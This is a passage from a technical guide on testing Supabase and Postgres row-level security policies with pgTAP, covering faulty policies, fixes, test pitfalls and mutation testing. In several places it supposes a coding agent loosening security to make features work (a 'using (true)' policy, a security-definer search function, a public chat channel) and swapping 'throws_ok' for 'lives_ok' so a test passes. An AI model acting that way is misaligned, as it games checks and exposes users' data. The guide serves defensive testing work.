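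To test the update policy, Ada can run `update documents set body = 'hacked'` as Ben, without a WHERE or RETURNING clause. The statement reads no columns, so Postgres applies only the update policies. Correct policies let Ben overwrite only his own workspace's document, while `using (true)` lets him overwrite every document in the database. Ada can then query as `postgres` to see which documents changed. She should run this test only on a local database, in a transaction that rolls back.

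#### Triggers that run before the check

Postgres runs BEFORE triggers before it evaluates WITH CHECK. If a trigger always sets `owner_id` to the current user and Cara tries to create a document in Ada's name, Postgres stores it in Cara's name without raising an error. That satisfies Ada's rule, but the `throws_ok` test fails because it expects an error. In such an app, the test should let the insert succeed and then check who owns the new row.

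### Assertions that accept too much

`lives_ok` passes if a statement raises no error. That works for an insert, but an update that changes no rows also raises no error. Supabase uses `lives_ok` to check that an owner can rename an organization in its longer example of an app with organizations. That test would pass even if a policy hid every organization from the owner. The file above instead uses `results_eq` with RETURNING for permitted updates and deletes, so the test fails unless exactly the expected row changes.

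Supabase's to-do example has a similar weakness in the opposite direction. To show that User 2 can't edit User 1's tasks, it runs an update that returns a 1 for each changed row, and uses `results_ne` to check that the result differs from a single 1. If the database blocks the update, the result is empty and the test passes. But User 1 has three tasks by that point, so if User 2 overwrites them all, the result is three 1s and the test still passes. `is_empty` would fail if User 2 overwrote the tasks.

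`throws_ok` accepts any exception if its error code and message arguments are both null, as they are in one call in pgTAP's own tests (*throwtap.sql* in Debian). An access test written that way passes even if the error comes from a misspelled column name. A test that specifies the code and message can also catch a broken policy when the forbidden row lacks a required value, because Postgres evaluates WITH CHECK before other constraints. If the policy works, Postgres still raises the 42501 error. If it doesn't, Postgres raises a different error for the missing value, and the test fails.

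`throws_ok` and `lives_ok` catch errors, so the transaction can continue. `is_empty` and `results_eq` generally don't, so an unexpected permission error inside either one stops the test file. The output then shows the error message and how far the file got.

pgTAP can also check the policies' definitions. Supabase's *pgTAP* describes `policies_are`, which fails if a table has any policy that isn't on an expected list. It would notice a debugging policy that somebody forgot to remove, but like the checks in the Security Advisor, it can't find out what Ben reads.

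### Positive controls

A positive control is a test that a permitted action works. Dan's empty result means little by itself, since an empty table would give the same result. But Cara ran the same query earlier in the same transaction and got two documents, so the table wasn't empty. For Ben, a single assertion tests both permitted and blocked access, because he has to see his own document and nothing else.

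The best control differs from its negative test in only one respect. Cara's two inserts are identical apart from the owner and the text, so a missing grant or a wrong workspace ID can't explain why the second fails. The control for Cara's failed deletion is Ada's successful deletion of the same row. Ada's test also shows that the row was still there, because otherwise her deletion would have returned nothing.

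For the rule that rights end with membership, Ada can keep both the user and the query the same and change only the membership. She can add these lines directly after the tests for Cara and raise the plan by one:

```sql
reset role;
delete from members
where user_id = 'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc';
set local role authenticated;   -- the claims are still Cara's

select is_empty(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
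  'Cara reads nothing once she has left the workspace');
```

The last assertion in the main file reads the table as `postgres`, because the number of rows a command returns doesn't always show what it changed. In some apps, a trigger keeps deleted records by filling in a `deleted_at` column and cancelling the DELETE, which then returns no rows. If a faulty policy lets Cara delete a document in such an app, `is_empty` passes even though the document disappears from everyone's screen. Ada would find this by checking as `postgres` that `deleted_at` is still null.

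This check has to run under a role that bypasses the policies, because they hide Ada's document from Ben. If he queried for it after trying to change it, he would get no rows whether he had failed, overwritten it or deleted it.

### The Basejump test helpers

Most of the file's bulk is user IDs and JSON. A package of helper functions from Basejump, an open-source starter kit for apps on Supabase, removes both. Part of the file looks like this with the helpers:

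```sql
begin;
select plan(3);

select tests.create_supabase_user('ada');
select tests.create_supabase_user('cara');

insert into members (workspace_id, user_id, role) values
  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   tests.get_supabase_uid('ada'), 'admin'),
  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   tests.get_supabase_uid('cara'), 'member');

insert into documents (workspace_id, owner_id, body) values
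  ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
   tests.get_supabase_uid('ada'), 'ada-doc');

select tests.authenticate_as('cara');

select results_eq(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
  array['ada-doc'],
  'Cara reads Ada''s document');

select is_empty(
  $$ update documents set body = 'hacked'
     where body = 'ada-doc' returning id $$,
  'Cara cannot edit Ada''s document');

select tests.clear_authentication();

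select throws_ok(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
  '42501',
  'permission denied for table documents',
  'A visitor has no grant to read documents');

select * from finish();
rollback;
```

`create_supabase_user` adds a row to `auth.users` and labels it with a short name, and `authenticate_as` switches to that user. `clear_authentication` both removes the user's details and sets the role to `anon`, so a test author can't forget one of them. The documentation doesn't list the claims that `authenticate_as` sets. If a policy reads anything beyond the user ID, Ada should run `select current_setting('request.jwt.claims', true)` after the call and compare the result with the claims in a real token.

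The `authenticate_as_service_role` helper switches to `service_role`, which has no grants on a new table under Supabase's new default, so setup code that relies on it can fail. `reset role` is a safer way to return to the original role. The `freeze_time` helper replaces `now()` with a fixed time for the rest of the test. But Postgres decides which function `now()` refers to when it creates a policy, so a policy condition such as `expires_at > now()` still uses the real clock. To test an expired invite, Ada can insert one that expired yesterday.

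The package shows few signs of active development. In December 2025, Basejump's *Supabase Test Helpers* listed version 0.0.6, which Supabase's guide still installs, as two years old. The same page listed 19,655 downloads in the previous 30 days, so many projects evidently rely on it. A package this small may not need many releases, but a change to the `auth` schema or the claims format could break it, and there may be nobody to fix it quickly.

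Installing the helpers also requires network access. Supabase recommends a setup file named `000-setup-tests-hooks.sql`, which runs first because test files run in alphabetical order. It downloads and installs a package manager, then the helpers. That is reasonable on a disposable local database, but Basejump advises against activating the package in production. For a suite of one or two files, the two `set local` lines are probably less trouble than the package, and they let a reviewer see exactly whom the test impersonates.

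### The same tests in TypeScript

A test in another language can use the same mechanism if it connects directly to Postgres. `supabase-test`, a TypeScript library from LaunchQL, connects to the local database by default as `supabase_admin`, a superuser, so any query run on that connection before switching roles bypasses every policy. According to skills.sh's *supabase test*, the library runs each test in its own transaction or savepoint and rolls it back afterwards. But in the pgTAP file, later tests see earlier changes, so Ada deletes `cara-edit` instead of `cara-doc`.

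The claim names also need checking. Constructive's *pgsql-test-jwt-context* describes a `setContext()` function that applies the role and claims with `SET LOCAL`. Its example puts the user ID in `jwt.claims.user_id`, which Supabase's `auth.uid()` doesn't read. Copied into a Supabase project, the example would set the right role but leave `auth.uid()` without a user ID.

TypeScript is convenient if the developers already test the app in it, and a loop over the cells of an access matrix is easier to write in TypeScript than in SQL. pgTAP tests need no driver or connection settings in their code, and an owner like Ada can paste a failing statement into a database console. Postgres evaluates the same policy conditions either way.

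Unlike pgTAP tests, tests written with Supabase's browser library sign in with a password and send requests through the Data API, so they receive real tokens and can't wrap their work in a transaction. Supabase's TypeScript version of the to-do tests creates random user IDs for each run so that old data doesn't interfere. To check that a forbidden edit failed, it signs back in as User 1 and confirms that the word "Hacked!" doesn't appear in the tasks. This is sounder than the SQL version's `results_ne`, but the test would also pass if User 1 got no tasks back.

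## Policy mistakes and the test that reveals each

A table can have RLS enabled, a policy for every command and a clean report from the Security Advisor, and still let Ben read all of Ada's documents. Most of the mistakes that cause this only show up when a particular user runs a particular query. The assertions below use the users and rows from the `documents` test file. Each one goes after the lines that switch to the user named in its comment.

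### Read policies that admit too many people

An agent that has to bring an empty list back might write this:

```sql
create policy "Signed-in users can read documents"
on documents for select
to authenticated
using (true);
```

A policy that only checks for a session blocks only visitors who haven't signed in. Dan, who has just signed up, can read every document, so the test "Dan reads no documents" fails. Bytewise's *6 Supabase RLS Misconfigs in 90% of Vibe-Coded Apps* (2026) lists a version that looks more careful, `using (auth.role() = 'authenticated')`, but it admits the same people because the condition is true for everyone who has signed in. The fix for both is to compare the row with the user, here through `members`.

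The next condition does consult `members`, and it keeps Dan out:

```sql
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id = workspace_id
      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
)
```

Inside the subquery, Postgres looks for the bare name `workspace_id` in `members` first and finds it there, so the line compares a column with itself. This has the same effect as leaving the comparison out. Ben's test, which expects only `ben-doc`, fails. Writing `documents.workspace_id` fixes the policy. The mistake is easier to see in the `qual` column of `pg_policies`, which shows the names Postgres used.

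#### An old policy beside the new ones

Suppose the app began as a private notebook, with one policy for everything:

```sql
create policy "Users manage their own documents"
on documents for all
to authenticated
using (owner_id = (select auth.uid()));
```

When Ada asked for workspaces, the agent wrote four strict policies but left this one in place. Permissive policies combine with "or", so this one can still allow actions that the strict policies don't. Cara can delete her own document, which only an admin should be able to do. Ben can insert a document into Ada's workspace if he names himself as the owner. After Cara leaves the workspace, she can still read what she wrote there. The mistake is easy to miss because the policy only covers a user's own documents and the read tests for Ben and Dan pass, but the test file also has an assertion for each of these three problems, and all three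 fail.

Adding another permissive policy can't fix this, so Ada has to drop the old one. Supabase recommends a separate policy for each operation, because `for all` doesn't show which operation the author intended.

Leaving out the `to` clause also widens a policy. HelpMeTest's *Testing Supabase Row Level Security Policies with pgTAP* uses a sample blog whose read policy has `using (published = true)` and no `to` clause. Its tests expect a visitor to see no posts, on the grounds that no policy gives `anon` access. But a policy without a role applies to everyone, so if `anon` has a grant on the table, a visitor would get the published posts and the test would fail. Whether the policy or the test needs fixing depends on whether the blog's owner wants visitors to read published posts.

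#### Conditions that are the wrong way round

The exam app's inverted check has an equivalent in a policy:

```sql
using (
  not exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id = documents.workspace_id
      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
)
```

Ben can now read Ada's documents but not his own. His read test and Cara's both fail. A suite that only checked whether Cara can edit or delete other people's documents might well pass, because she can't see any documents in her own workspace.

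A `not exists` can also be dangerous when the logic is right. Say Ada adds a `bans` table and a restrictive policy that refuses anyone listed in it:

```sql
create policy "Banned users read nothing"
on documents as restrictive for select
to authenticated
using (
  not exists (
    select 1 from bans
    where bans.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
);
```

Postgres runs the policy's subquery with the user's own rights. If `bans` has RLS but no policy that lets people see their own ban, the subquery finds nothing, `not exists` is true, and the ban has no effect. The same mistake in a membership check would lock everybody out, so somebody would notice it. To test the rule, as `postgres`, Ada inserts a ban for Cara, then reads the documents as Cara and should get none. A policy on `bans` that lets users see their own row fixes the problem.

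#### A flag that users can set themselves

```sql
create policy "Support staff read everything"
on documents for select
to authenticated
using (((select auth.jwt()) -> 'user_metadata' ->> 'is_admin')::bool);
```

A policy that relies on `user_metadata` to identify support staff is unsafe because users can edit their own `user_metadata`. Supabase's *RLS References user_metadata* shows a call that bypasses this check, `updateUser({ data: { is_admin: true } })`. A user can run it from the browser, and the policy will treat them as support staff once they get a new token.

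The test file doesn't catch this, because its simulated claims contain no `user_metadata`. The condition is null for everyone, and every refusal succeeds. Dan needs the claims that he could give himself:

```sql
-- as Dan
set local request.jwt.claims =
  '{"sub": "dddddddd-dddd-dddd-dddd-dddddddddddd",
    "role": "authenticated",
    "user_metadata": {"is_admin": true}}';

select is_empty(
  $$ select body from documents $$,
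  'Dan cannot make himself support staff');
```

Users can edit their own `user_metadata`, so a policy that relies on a flag stored there is unsafe. A tester can reveal this mistake by setting the flag on an ordinary account and checking whether the account gains access, but only if they know the flag's name. Searching `pg_policies` for `user_meta` finds policies that use other flags, except where the flag is read inside a function that the policy calls. The flag belongs in `app_metadata`, or in a table that only the server can write to.

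### Rules about new rows

An INSERT policy on `documents` has to check two things, and it is easy to write only one of them:

```sql
create policy "Members create documents"
on documents for insert
to authenticated
with check (
  exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id = documents.workspace_id
      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
);
```

Cara can use this to create a document in Ada's name. The test that expects an error fails because her insert succeeds. Adding `owner_id = (select auth.uid())` with an `and` fixes the policy. If the policy had only the `owner_id` condition, Cara's test would pass, but Ben could create documents in Ada's workspace. Giving `owner_id` a default of `auth.uid()` doesn't help, since a default only applies when the client leaves the column out.

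On `members`, the ownership rule that `documents` was missing is itself the mistake:

```sql
create policy "Users can join workspaces"
on members for insert
to authenticated
with check (user_id = (select auth.uid()));
```

A row in `members` isn't something a user owns. It gives the user rights over other people's data. Dan can add a row in his own name, with Ada's workspace and whatever role he likes:

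```sql
-- as Dan
select throws_ok(
  $$ insert into members (workspace_id, user_id, role) values
     ('11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111',
      'dddddddd-dddd-dddd-dddd-dddddddddddd', 'admin') $$,
  '42501',
  'new row violates row-level security policy for table "members"',
  'Dan cannot add himself to Ada''s workspace');
```

He does need the workspace's ID, which is too long to guess. But former members know it, and it may appear in links that people share, so it shouldn't be the only protection.

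An update policy with the same condition is as bad. Cara can promote herself, and Ben can change the `workspace_id` of his own membership and arrive in Ada's workspace as an admin:

```sql
-- as Cara
select is_empty(
  $$ update members set role = 'admin'
     where user_id = 'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc'
     returning role $$,
  'Cara cannot make herself an admin');

-- as Ben
select throws_ok(
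  $$ update members
     set workspace_id = '11111111-1111-1111-1111-111111111111'
     where user_id = 'bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb' $$,
  '42501',
  'new row violates row-level security policy for table "members"',
  'Ben cannot move his membership to Ada''s workspace');
```

The expected results differ because Ben, as an admin, can edit memberships in his own workspace. Postgres lets him select the existing row for the update but rejects the new version of it.

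### The recursion error on `members`

Only admins should be able to add, change or remove members, and only they should see the whole list. The obvious way to write the last rule is to look the admin up in the same table:

```sql
create policy "Admins see their workspace's members"
on members for select
to authenticated
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from members as mine
    where mine.workspace_id = members.workspace_id
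      and mine.user_id = (select auth.uid())
      and mine.role = 'admin'
  )
);
```

Postgres adds this condition to queries on `members`. The condition itself reads `members`, so Postgres has to add it again, without end. Postgres detects the loop and raises error 42P17, `infinite recursion detected in policy for relation "members"`. Queries on `documents` also fail because their policy reads `members`, and the whole app stops working for signed-in users. Two tables can cause the same error if their policies read each other. In Supabase's example, the policy on a table of lists checks who the list is shared with, and the policy on the sharing table checks who owns the list.

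The error itself leaks nothing, but a hasty repair can. Turning RLS off on `members` ends the recursion, and anyone with a grant can then join any workspace. Replacing the condition with `true` also ends it, because there is no subquery left. The documents come back, and every test on `documents` passes. Dan, however, can now download a list of who works with whom, including all the workspace IDs. Only a test on `members` reveals that:

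```sql
-- as Ben
select results_eq(
  $$ select user_id from members $$,
  array['bbbbbbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbb-bbbbbbbbbbbb'::uuid],
  'Ben sees only the members of his own workspace');
```

The safe repair moves the lookup into a function that runs with its owner's rights, which Postgres calls SECURITY DEFINER:

```sql
create schema if not exists private;
grant usage on schema private to authenticated;

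create function private.admin_workspace_ids()
returns setof uuid
language sql stable
security definer
set search_path = ''
as $$
  select workspace_id from public.members
  where user_id = (select auth.uid()) and role = 'admin'
$$;

revoke execute on function private.admin_workspace_ids() from public;
grant execute on function private.admin_workspace_ids() to authenticated;
```

After dropping the faulty policies, Ada can write the new ones without a loop:

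```sql
create policy "Users see their own membership, admins see all"
on members for select to authenticated
using (
  user_id = (select auth.uid())
  or workspace_id in (select private.admin_workspace_ids())
);

create policy "Admins add members"
on members for insert to authenticated
with check (workspace_id in (select private.admin_workspace_ids()));

create policy "Admins change members"
on members for update to authenticated
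using (workspace_id in (select private.admin_workspace_ids()));

create policy "Admins remove members"
on members for delete to authenticated
using (workspace_id in (select private.admin_workspace_ids()));
```

The function's owner on Supabase is `postgres`, which bypasses RLS, so the lookup doesn't trigger the policy again. If the owner can't bypass RLS, the recursion can persist. The function skips the policies on `members`, so its own `where` clause has to restrict the result to the caller. It takes no arguments, so nobody can use it to look up another user, and it sits in a schema that the Data API doesn't expose. The empty `search_path` forces the author to write `public.members` in full. Without this setting, a caller might be able to substitute another table of the same name.

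A version that takes the workspace as an argument can fail if the argument has the same name as the column. In an SQL function, `workspace_id = workspace_id` then compares the column with itself, so an admin of any workspace becomes an admin of all of them.

### Columns that users shouldn't change

This policy lets Cara edit her own profile:

```sql
create policy "Users update their own profile"
on profiles for update
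to authenticated
using (id = (select auth.uid()));
```

The policy also lets Cara set `plan` to the most expensive one. Revoking the right to update that column prevents this, as Bytewise advises. Adding `with check (id = (select auth.uid()))` changes nothing, because Postgres already applies the USING condition to the new row when an update policy has no WITH CHECK clause, and Cara's ID is the same before and after she upgrades herself. The missing clause is still commonly blamed. Bytewise, for instance, prints nearly the same policy under a comment that wrongly says a missing WITH CHECK lets users make themselves admin.

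WITH CHECK can't require a column to stay unchanged, because it tests only the new version of the row. Requiring `plan = 'free'` would stop users from upgrading themselves, but it would also stop paying customers from changing their email address.

WITH CHECK matters when the USING condition is broad, but even then it covers less than people expect. The PostgreSQL 10 manual included a policy meant to let users view every row but modify only their own, with the ownership rule in WITH CHECK. Deleting a row creates no new version to check, so users could delete everyone's rows. Самойлов reported this as a security problem in *Incorrect description of the WITH CHECK in the row security can lead*. The current manual uses two policies instead.

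#### Column grants

For `plan`, the simplest repair is a grant that leaves it out:

```sql
revoke update on profiles from authenticated;
grant update (email) on profiles to authenticated;
```

The first line is essential. `revoke update (plan)` on its own has no effect while the role may still update the whole table. The two tests differ only in the column:

```sql
-- as Cara, who has a row in profiles
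select results_eq(
  $$ update profiles set email = 'cara2@test.com'
     where id = 'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc'
     returning email $$,
  array['cara2@test.com'],
  'Cara changes her email address');

select throws_ok(
  $$ update profiles set plan = 'enterprise'
     where id = 'cccccccc-cccc-cccc-cccc-cccccccccccc' $$,
  '42501',
  'permission denied for table profiles',
  'Cara cannot change her plan');
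```

Leaving `plan` out of the update grant doesn't stop users from setting it on insert. In Ada's matrix, nobody can create a profile from the browser, but many apps allow it. In such an app, Cara could create her profile with the top plan, or delete her existing profile and create a new one with that plan, so the insert grant has to leave out `plan` too.

Column grants also enforce the rule that nobody moves a document to another workspace. Ada is an admin of both workspaces, so a row policy that checks her role would allow the move. Revoking the table-wide update grant and then running `grant update (body, owner_id) on documents` prevents it.

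#### Triggers

Ada's rule about document owners is harder. An admin may change the owner, but only to another member. She could put the membership requirement in WITH CHECK, which would stop her from giving a document to Ben. It would also stop her from correcting a typo in a document whose owner has left, since the new version would still name a former member. A trigger sees both versions and can check only actual changes:

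```sql
create function private.check_new_owner()
returns trigger
language plpgsql
as $$
begin
  if new.owner_id is distinct from old.owner_id
     and not exists (
       select 1 from public.members
       where members.workspace_id = new.workspace_id
         and members.user_id = new.owner_id
     )
  then
    raise exception 'The new owner must be a member';
  end if;
  return new;
end;
$$;

create trigger check_new_owner
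before update on documents
for each row execute function private.check_new_owner();
```

Acting as Ada, the test tries to give a document to Ben and checks for this message. Some triggers restore the old value instead of raising an error, as a reply in *Help with Implementing Supabase RLS Policy for Specific Field Update* suggests. The update then appears to succeed, so the test has to read the column afterwards.

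A trigger could also protect `plan`, but it has to let the server change it. It can do that by blocking changes only when `current_user` is `anon` or `authenticated`. The trigger function must not be `SECURITY DEFINER`, because `current_user` would then be the function's owner and the trigger would not block any changes.

#### A separate table

Ada could also move `plan` to a table called `subscriptions`, which users may read but not write to. The policies stay simple, and the browser can request every column without an error. Existing code has to change, so this option suits a new app better.

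If somebody later adds a `credits` column to `profiles`, column grants keep users from changing it until somebody grants them the right, but a trigger that mentions only `plan` doesn't stop them.

### Views and functions that run with their owner's rights

Policies on a table don't protect it from a view like this one:

```sql
create view document_list as
select id, workspace_id, owner_id, body from documents;
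```

By default, Postgres checks access to the underlying table with the rights and policies of the view's owner, as PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains. On Supabase the owner is usually `postgres`, so Ben gets every document:

```sql
-- as Ben
select results_eq(
  $$ select body from document_list $$,
  array['ben-doc'],
  'The view shows Ben only his own document');
```

A view may also allow writes. If it selects from a single table without grouping, `distinct`, `limit` or similar clauses, Postgres applies changes made through the view to the table. The user needs a grant on the view but none on the table. The old Supabase default also grants all privileges on new views, so a stranger could delete Ada's documents through `document_list`.

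The repair is one line:

```sql
alter view document_list set (security_invoker = true);
```

The caller's own grants and policies then apply, as if the query had gone to the table. This option requires Postgres 15 or later.

Calling `auth.uid()` in a view doesn't show whose policies apply. When Ben queries the view, the function returns his ID even if the view's owner determines which policies apply. CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* demonstrates the same behavior with Postgres's own `user` function.

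That behaviour has a legitimate use. If Ada decides that admins should see members' email addresses but not their plans, neither row policies nor column grants can do it, but a view with its owner's rights can:

```sql
create view member_emails with (security_barrier = true) as
select members.workspace_id, profiles.email
from members
join profiles on profiles.id = members.user_id
where members.workspace_id in (select private.admin_workspace_ids());

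revoke all on member_emails from anon, authenticated;
grant select on member_emails to authenticated;
```

The `security_barrier` option makes Postgres apply the view's condition before running any untrusted function in the user's query. The advisor will report this view as an error, and Ada can record why the view exists. The view's protection depends entirely on the last line of its query, so it needs tests for Cara and Ben, as any table does.

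Materialized views have neither policies nor a `security_invoker` option. The fix is to revoke all access from `anon` and `authenticated` and let users read the data through an ordinary view whose `WHERE` clause limits the rows they see. The test passes if reading the materialized view as Dan fails with `permission denied`.

#### Functions

Suppose search returned nothing while the policies were broken, and the agent got it working with `security definer`:

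```sql
create function public.search_documents(term text)
returns setof documents
language sql
security definer
as $$
  select * from public.documents
  where body ilike '%' || term || '%'
$$;
```

Anyone who may call this function can send a POST request to `/rest/v1/rpc/search_documents` with an empty search term and receive every document. The caller's grants on `documents` and the policies don't prevent this. The test runs `select body from search_documents('doc')` as Ben and passes only if it returns `ben-doc` and nothing else. Search needs no special rights, so `alter function search_documents(text) security invoker` fixes the leak.

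Supabase advises developers never to put a SECURITY DEFINER function in an exposed schema. That is a good default, though PostgREST's manual does exactly this in its example of a login function, because a visitor has to be able to call it before having any rights. Accepting an invite is a similar case. Dan can't be allowed to insert himself into `members`, yet somebody has to add him when he opens a valid link:

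```sql
create function public.accept_invite(invite_token text)
returns void
language plpgsql
security definer
set search_path = ''
as $$
declare
  target uuid;
begin
  delete from public.invites
  where token = invite_token
  returning workspace_id into target;

  if target is null then
    raise exception 'Invalid invite';
  end if;

  insert into public.members (workspace_id, user_id, role)
  values (target, (select auth.uid()), 'member');
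end;
$$;

revoke execute on function public.accept_invite(text)
  from public, anon, authenticated;
grant execute on function public.accept_invite(text) to authenticated;
```

The caller supplies only the token, because if the function also accepted a role or a workspace ID, Dan could choose his own. The tests check that a wrong token raises the error, the right one makes Dan an ordinary member of the right workspace, and the same token fails the second time.

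### Files and live channels

A storage bucket accepts no uploads until a policy on `storage.objects`, which has a row for every file, allows them. The mistake usually comes with the first policy, which often names only the bucket:

```sql
create policy "Signed-in users read attachments"
on storage.objects for select
to authenticated
using (bucket_id = 'attachments');
```

Dan can list and download every attachment in the app. If each workspace's files are in a folder named after its ID, the policy can check membership:

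```sql
using (
  bucket_id = 'attachments'
  and exists (
    select 1 from public.members
    where members.workspace_id::text
          = (storage.foldername(objects.name))[1]
      and members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
  )
)
```

The `objects.` before `name` matters because a bare `name` would refer to the column in `members` if that table ever had one called `name`. Ada can test the policy in pgTAP by inserting a bucket and a file's row as `postgres`, then querying `storage.objects` as Ben.

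Such a test can't cover downloads through a public bucket's public address or through a signed URL, which is a temporary link to a file, because Storage doesn't check the policies during either kind of download. According to Supabase's *Storage Access Control*, Storage checks the policies for a signed URL when somebody creates the link. If Cara creates one and then leaves the workspace, it should keep working until it expires.

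Supabase's Realtime service sends live updates to the browser. Updates about changed rows follow the policies of the table those rows are in. Broadcast, which sends messages between clients, and Presence, which shows who is online, follow policies on the `realtime.messages` table, but only in private channels. If the app's code opens a channel without `private: true`, these policies have no effect, and Supabase notes that any signed-in client can then send and receive messages there. To prevent this, Ada has to turn off "Allow public access" in the Realtime settings.

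A suitable policy compares the channel's name with the user's memberships:

```sql
create policy "Members receive their workspace's messages"
on realtime.messages for select
to authenticated
using (
  exists (
    select 1 from public.members
    where members.user_id = (select auth.uid())
      and 'workspace:' || members.workspace_id::text
          = (select realtime.topic())
  )
);
```

Sending messages requires a matching INSERT policy. The most direct test is to sign in as Ben and try to join the channel for Ada's workspace.

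Agents tend to write a migration that enables RLS on `realtime.messages`, where it is already on. That statement fails with `must be owner of table messages`, and Postgres skips the rest of the migration, including the policies. Without them, private channels refuse everyone, and the quickest way to get the chat working is to make the channel public.

Realtime also checks permissions less often than the Data API does. According to Supabase's *Realtime Authorization*, it checks them when a client joins a channel and when the client sends a new token. After Ada removes Cara, Cara keeps receiving messages on an open channel until her token expires or her browser replaces it. If "rights end with membership" means they end immediately, chat messages need a shorter token lifetime or a different design.

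### What RLS can't hide

Even if every policy is correct, the unique constraint on `profiles.email` reveals registered addresses through updates as well as inserts. If Cara tries to change her own address to `ben@test.com`, she gets error 23505 (duplicate value) and learns that Ben has an account.

Whether this matters depends on the app, and it could be serious for a dating site or a clinic. Cara has to guess each address, though, and many sign-up forms reveal the same thing. Ada could drop the constraint, or let only the server change addresses after the user has confirmed them. PostgreSQL's manual suggests using generated values as keys instead of values that have meaning outside the database.

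Foreign keys leak in a similar way. If a `comments` table refers to `documents` and anyone may insert a comment, Ben can try a document ID and see from the result whether the document exists. This is easy if the IDs are sequential, like invoice numbers, but impractical if they are random. A policy on `comments` can also prevent the leak by requiring the user to be a member of the document's workspace. Postgres evaluates WITH CHECK before it checks constraints, so Ben gets the same refusal whether or not the document exists.

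RLS doesn't hide the names of tables and columns. With the older anon key, anyone could download an API description that listed them all. Supabase has blocked this for publishable keys, but an app that still ships an anon key may reveal that it has a table called `bans`, even to people who can't read any of its rows.

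## Proving that the tests can fail

pgTAP prints the same `ok` whether an access test passed because the database refused a forbidden action or because the test never really attempted it.

### How a suite passes while data is exposed

A suite may run its queries as the table's owner or another role that bypasses the policies. Flavio Copes warns that a client with the secret key "passes every check and validates nothing". That is true of tests of allowed actions. But a test that expects Dan to get no documents would fail, because an exempt role gets all of them, so this mistake mostly goes unnoticed in suites without negative tests. One assertion after each role switch rules it out:

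```sql
select ok(row_security_active('documents'),
  'Policies apply to the current role');
```

The function returns false if RLS is off for the table or the current role is exempt.

The positive controls catch an empty `documents` table, but they may not notice that one particular row is missing. If the setup never inserts `ada-doc`, or a test looks for `ada_doc`, Ben can't read it under any policy, and the other tests still find plenty of rows. Makerkit's *Database Testing with pgTAP*, a guide from the maker of a starter kit for web apps, repeats the query as `postgres` after the refusal:

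```sql
-- as Ben
select is_empty(
  $$ select id from documents where body = 'ada-doc' $$,
  'Ben cannot read Ada''s document');

reset role;
select isnt_empty(
  $$ select id from documents where body = 'ada-doc' $$,
  'Ada''s document exists');
```

The two queries should be identical, so that a misspelled value makes the second one fail.

A wrong user ID is harder to spot than a missing one. If the ID is missing, `auth.uid()` is null and nearly every test that expects a refusal passes, which is why the `documents` file checks the ID. But that check also passes if Ada mistypes one digit of Ben's ID and copies the mistake into the expected value. "Ben" is then a user with no memberships, like Dan, so his tests pass even if the policy admits members of any workspace. Only his positive control, reading `ben-doc`, fails. If the ID isn't a UUID, as in `"sub": "ben"`, `auth.uid()` raises an error,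 and a `throws_ok` that accepts any error passes as if access had been refused.

A test that accepts an error code without checking its message can pass because of a missing grant rather than a policy. A sample test in Perino's *rlsgrid*, a tool that generates pgTAP tests from a database's policies, expects a visitor's SELECT to raise error 42501 with any message. A policy that hides every row doesn't raise an error on a read, so the test passes if the grant is missing but fails if the visitor has the grant and the policies hide the rows.

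Forbidden updates cause the opposite problem. `lives_ok` passes whether Postgres silently blocked Ben's update or let him overwrite Ada's document. The advice on testing these updates is muddled. Copes says that writes "fail loudly", but his example is an insert. One Makerkit example expects a forbidden update to raise an error, while another correctly runs the update and then checks that the title hasn't changed. The first Makerkit example would fail against a sound policy, and an agent told to make it pass might well replace `throws_ok` with `lives_ok`.

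### Mutation testing

Ada could look for each of these problems by hand, but she would have to think of them all. She can check more directly with mutation testing, which means weakening one rule, running the suite and seeing whether any test fails. The weakened copy is called a mutant. If every test still passes, the mutant has survived, and the tests would miss the same mistake if someone made it in the real app.

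Mutation testing dates to the 1970s, according to *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), a post by Trail of Bits, a security firm that builds mutation testing tools for smart contracts. In 2007, Martin and Xie's *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* applied the technique to rules in XACML, a standard language for access policies. Its 11 kinds of mutation include making a condition always true and swapping "permit" for "deny". *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) credits Martin's group with the first work of this sort.

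Mutation testing is a stricter measure than coverage, which counts how much of the code the tests run. Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* (2025) describes a function that enforces a minimum deposit. Its tests run every line and branch but would still pass if someone changed the minimum to 2 ether. The linter pgrls counts a policy as covered if a test has queried its table with a role and command that the policy applies to. A test in which Cara reads one document is enough, even if the policy is `using (true)`.

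The result of mutation testing is a score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that the suite detects}}{\text{mutants that change behaviour}}$$

*Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants (deliberately altered policies) that the tests detect, excluding mutants that behave the same as the original. Martin and Xie divided by all mutants, which gives a lower score if some of them don't change the policy's behavior.

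Postgres makes the procedure cheap because rolling back a transaction undoes changes to policies and grants as well as to data. Ada can save each mutant as a small SQL file and have a script insert it after the `begin` of the test file:

```bash
for mutant in mutants/*.sql; do
  sed "/^begin;/r $mutant" documents_rls.test.sql > mutated.sql
  if pg_prove -d "$LOCAL_DB_URL" mutated.sql > result.txt 2>&1
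  then echo "SURVIVED  $mutant"
  else echo "caught    $mutant"; grep "not ok\|ERROR\|Failed" result.txt
  fi
done
```

The unmodified suite has to pass first, or the script will report every mutant as caught. A typo in a mutant can stop the test file, which also looks like a catch, so Ada should check what failed.

### Eight mutants of `documents`

The example starts from correct policies, a column grant that lets users update only `body` and `owner_id`, and the `document_list` view with `security_invoker` on. Each numbered change goes in its own file:

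```sql
-- 1. Disable RLS
alter table documents disable row level security;

-- 2. Replace the read condition with true
alter policy "Members read their workspace's documents"
on documents using (true);

-- 3. Drop the ownership check on insert
alter policy "Members create documents" on documents
with check (
  exists (
    select 1 from members
    where members.workspace_id = documents.workspace_id
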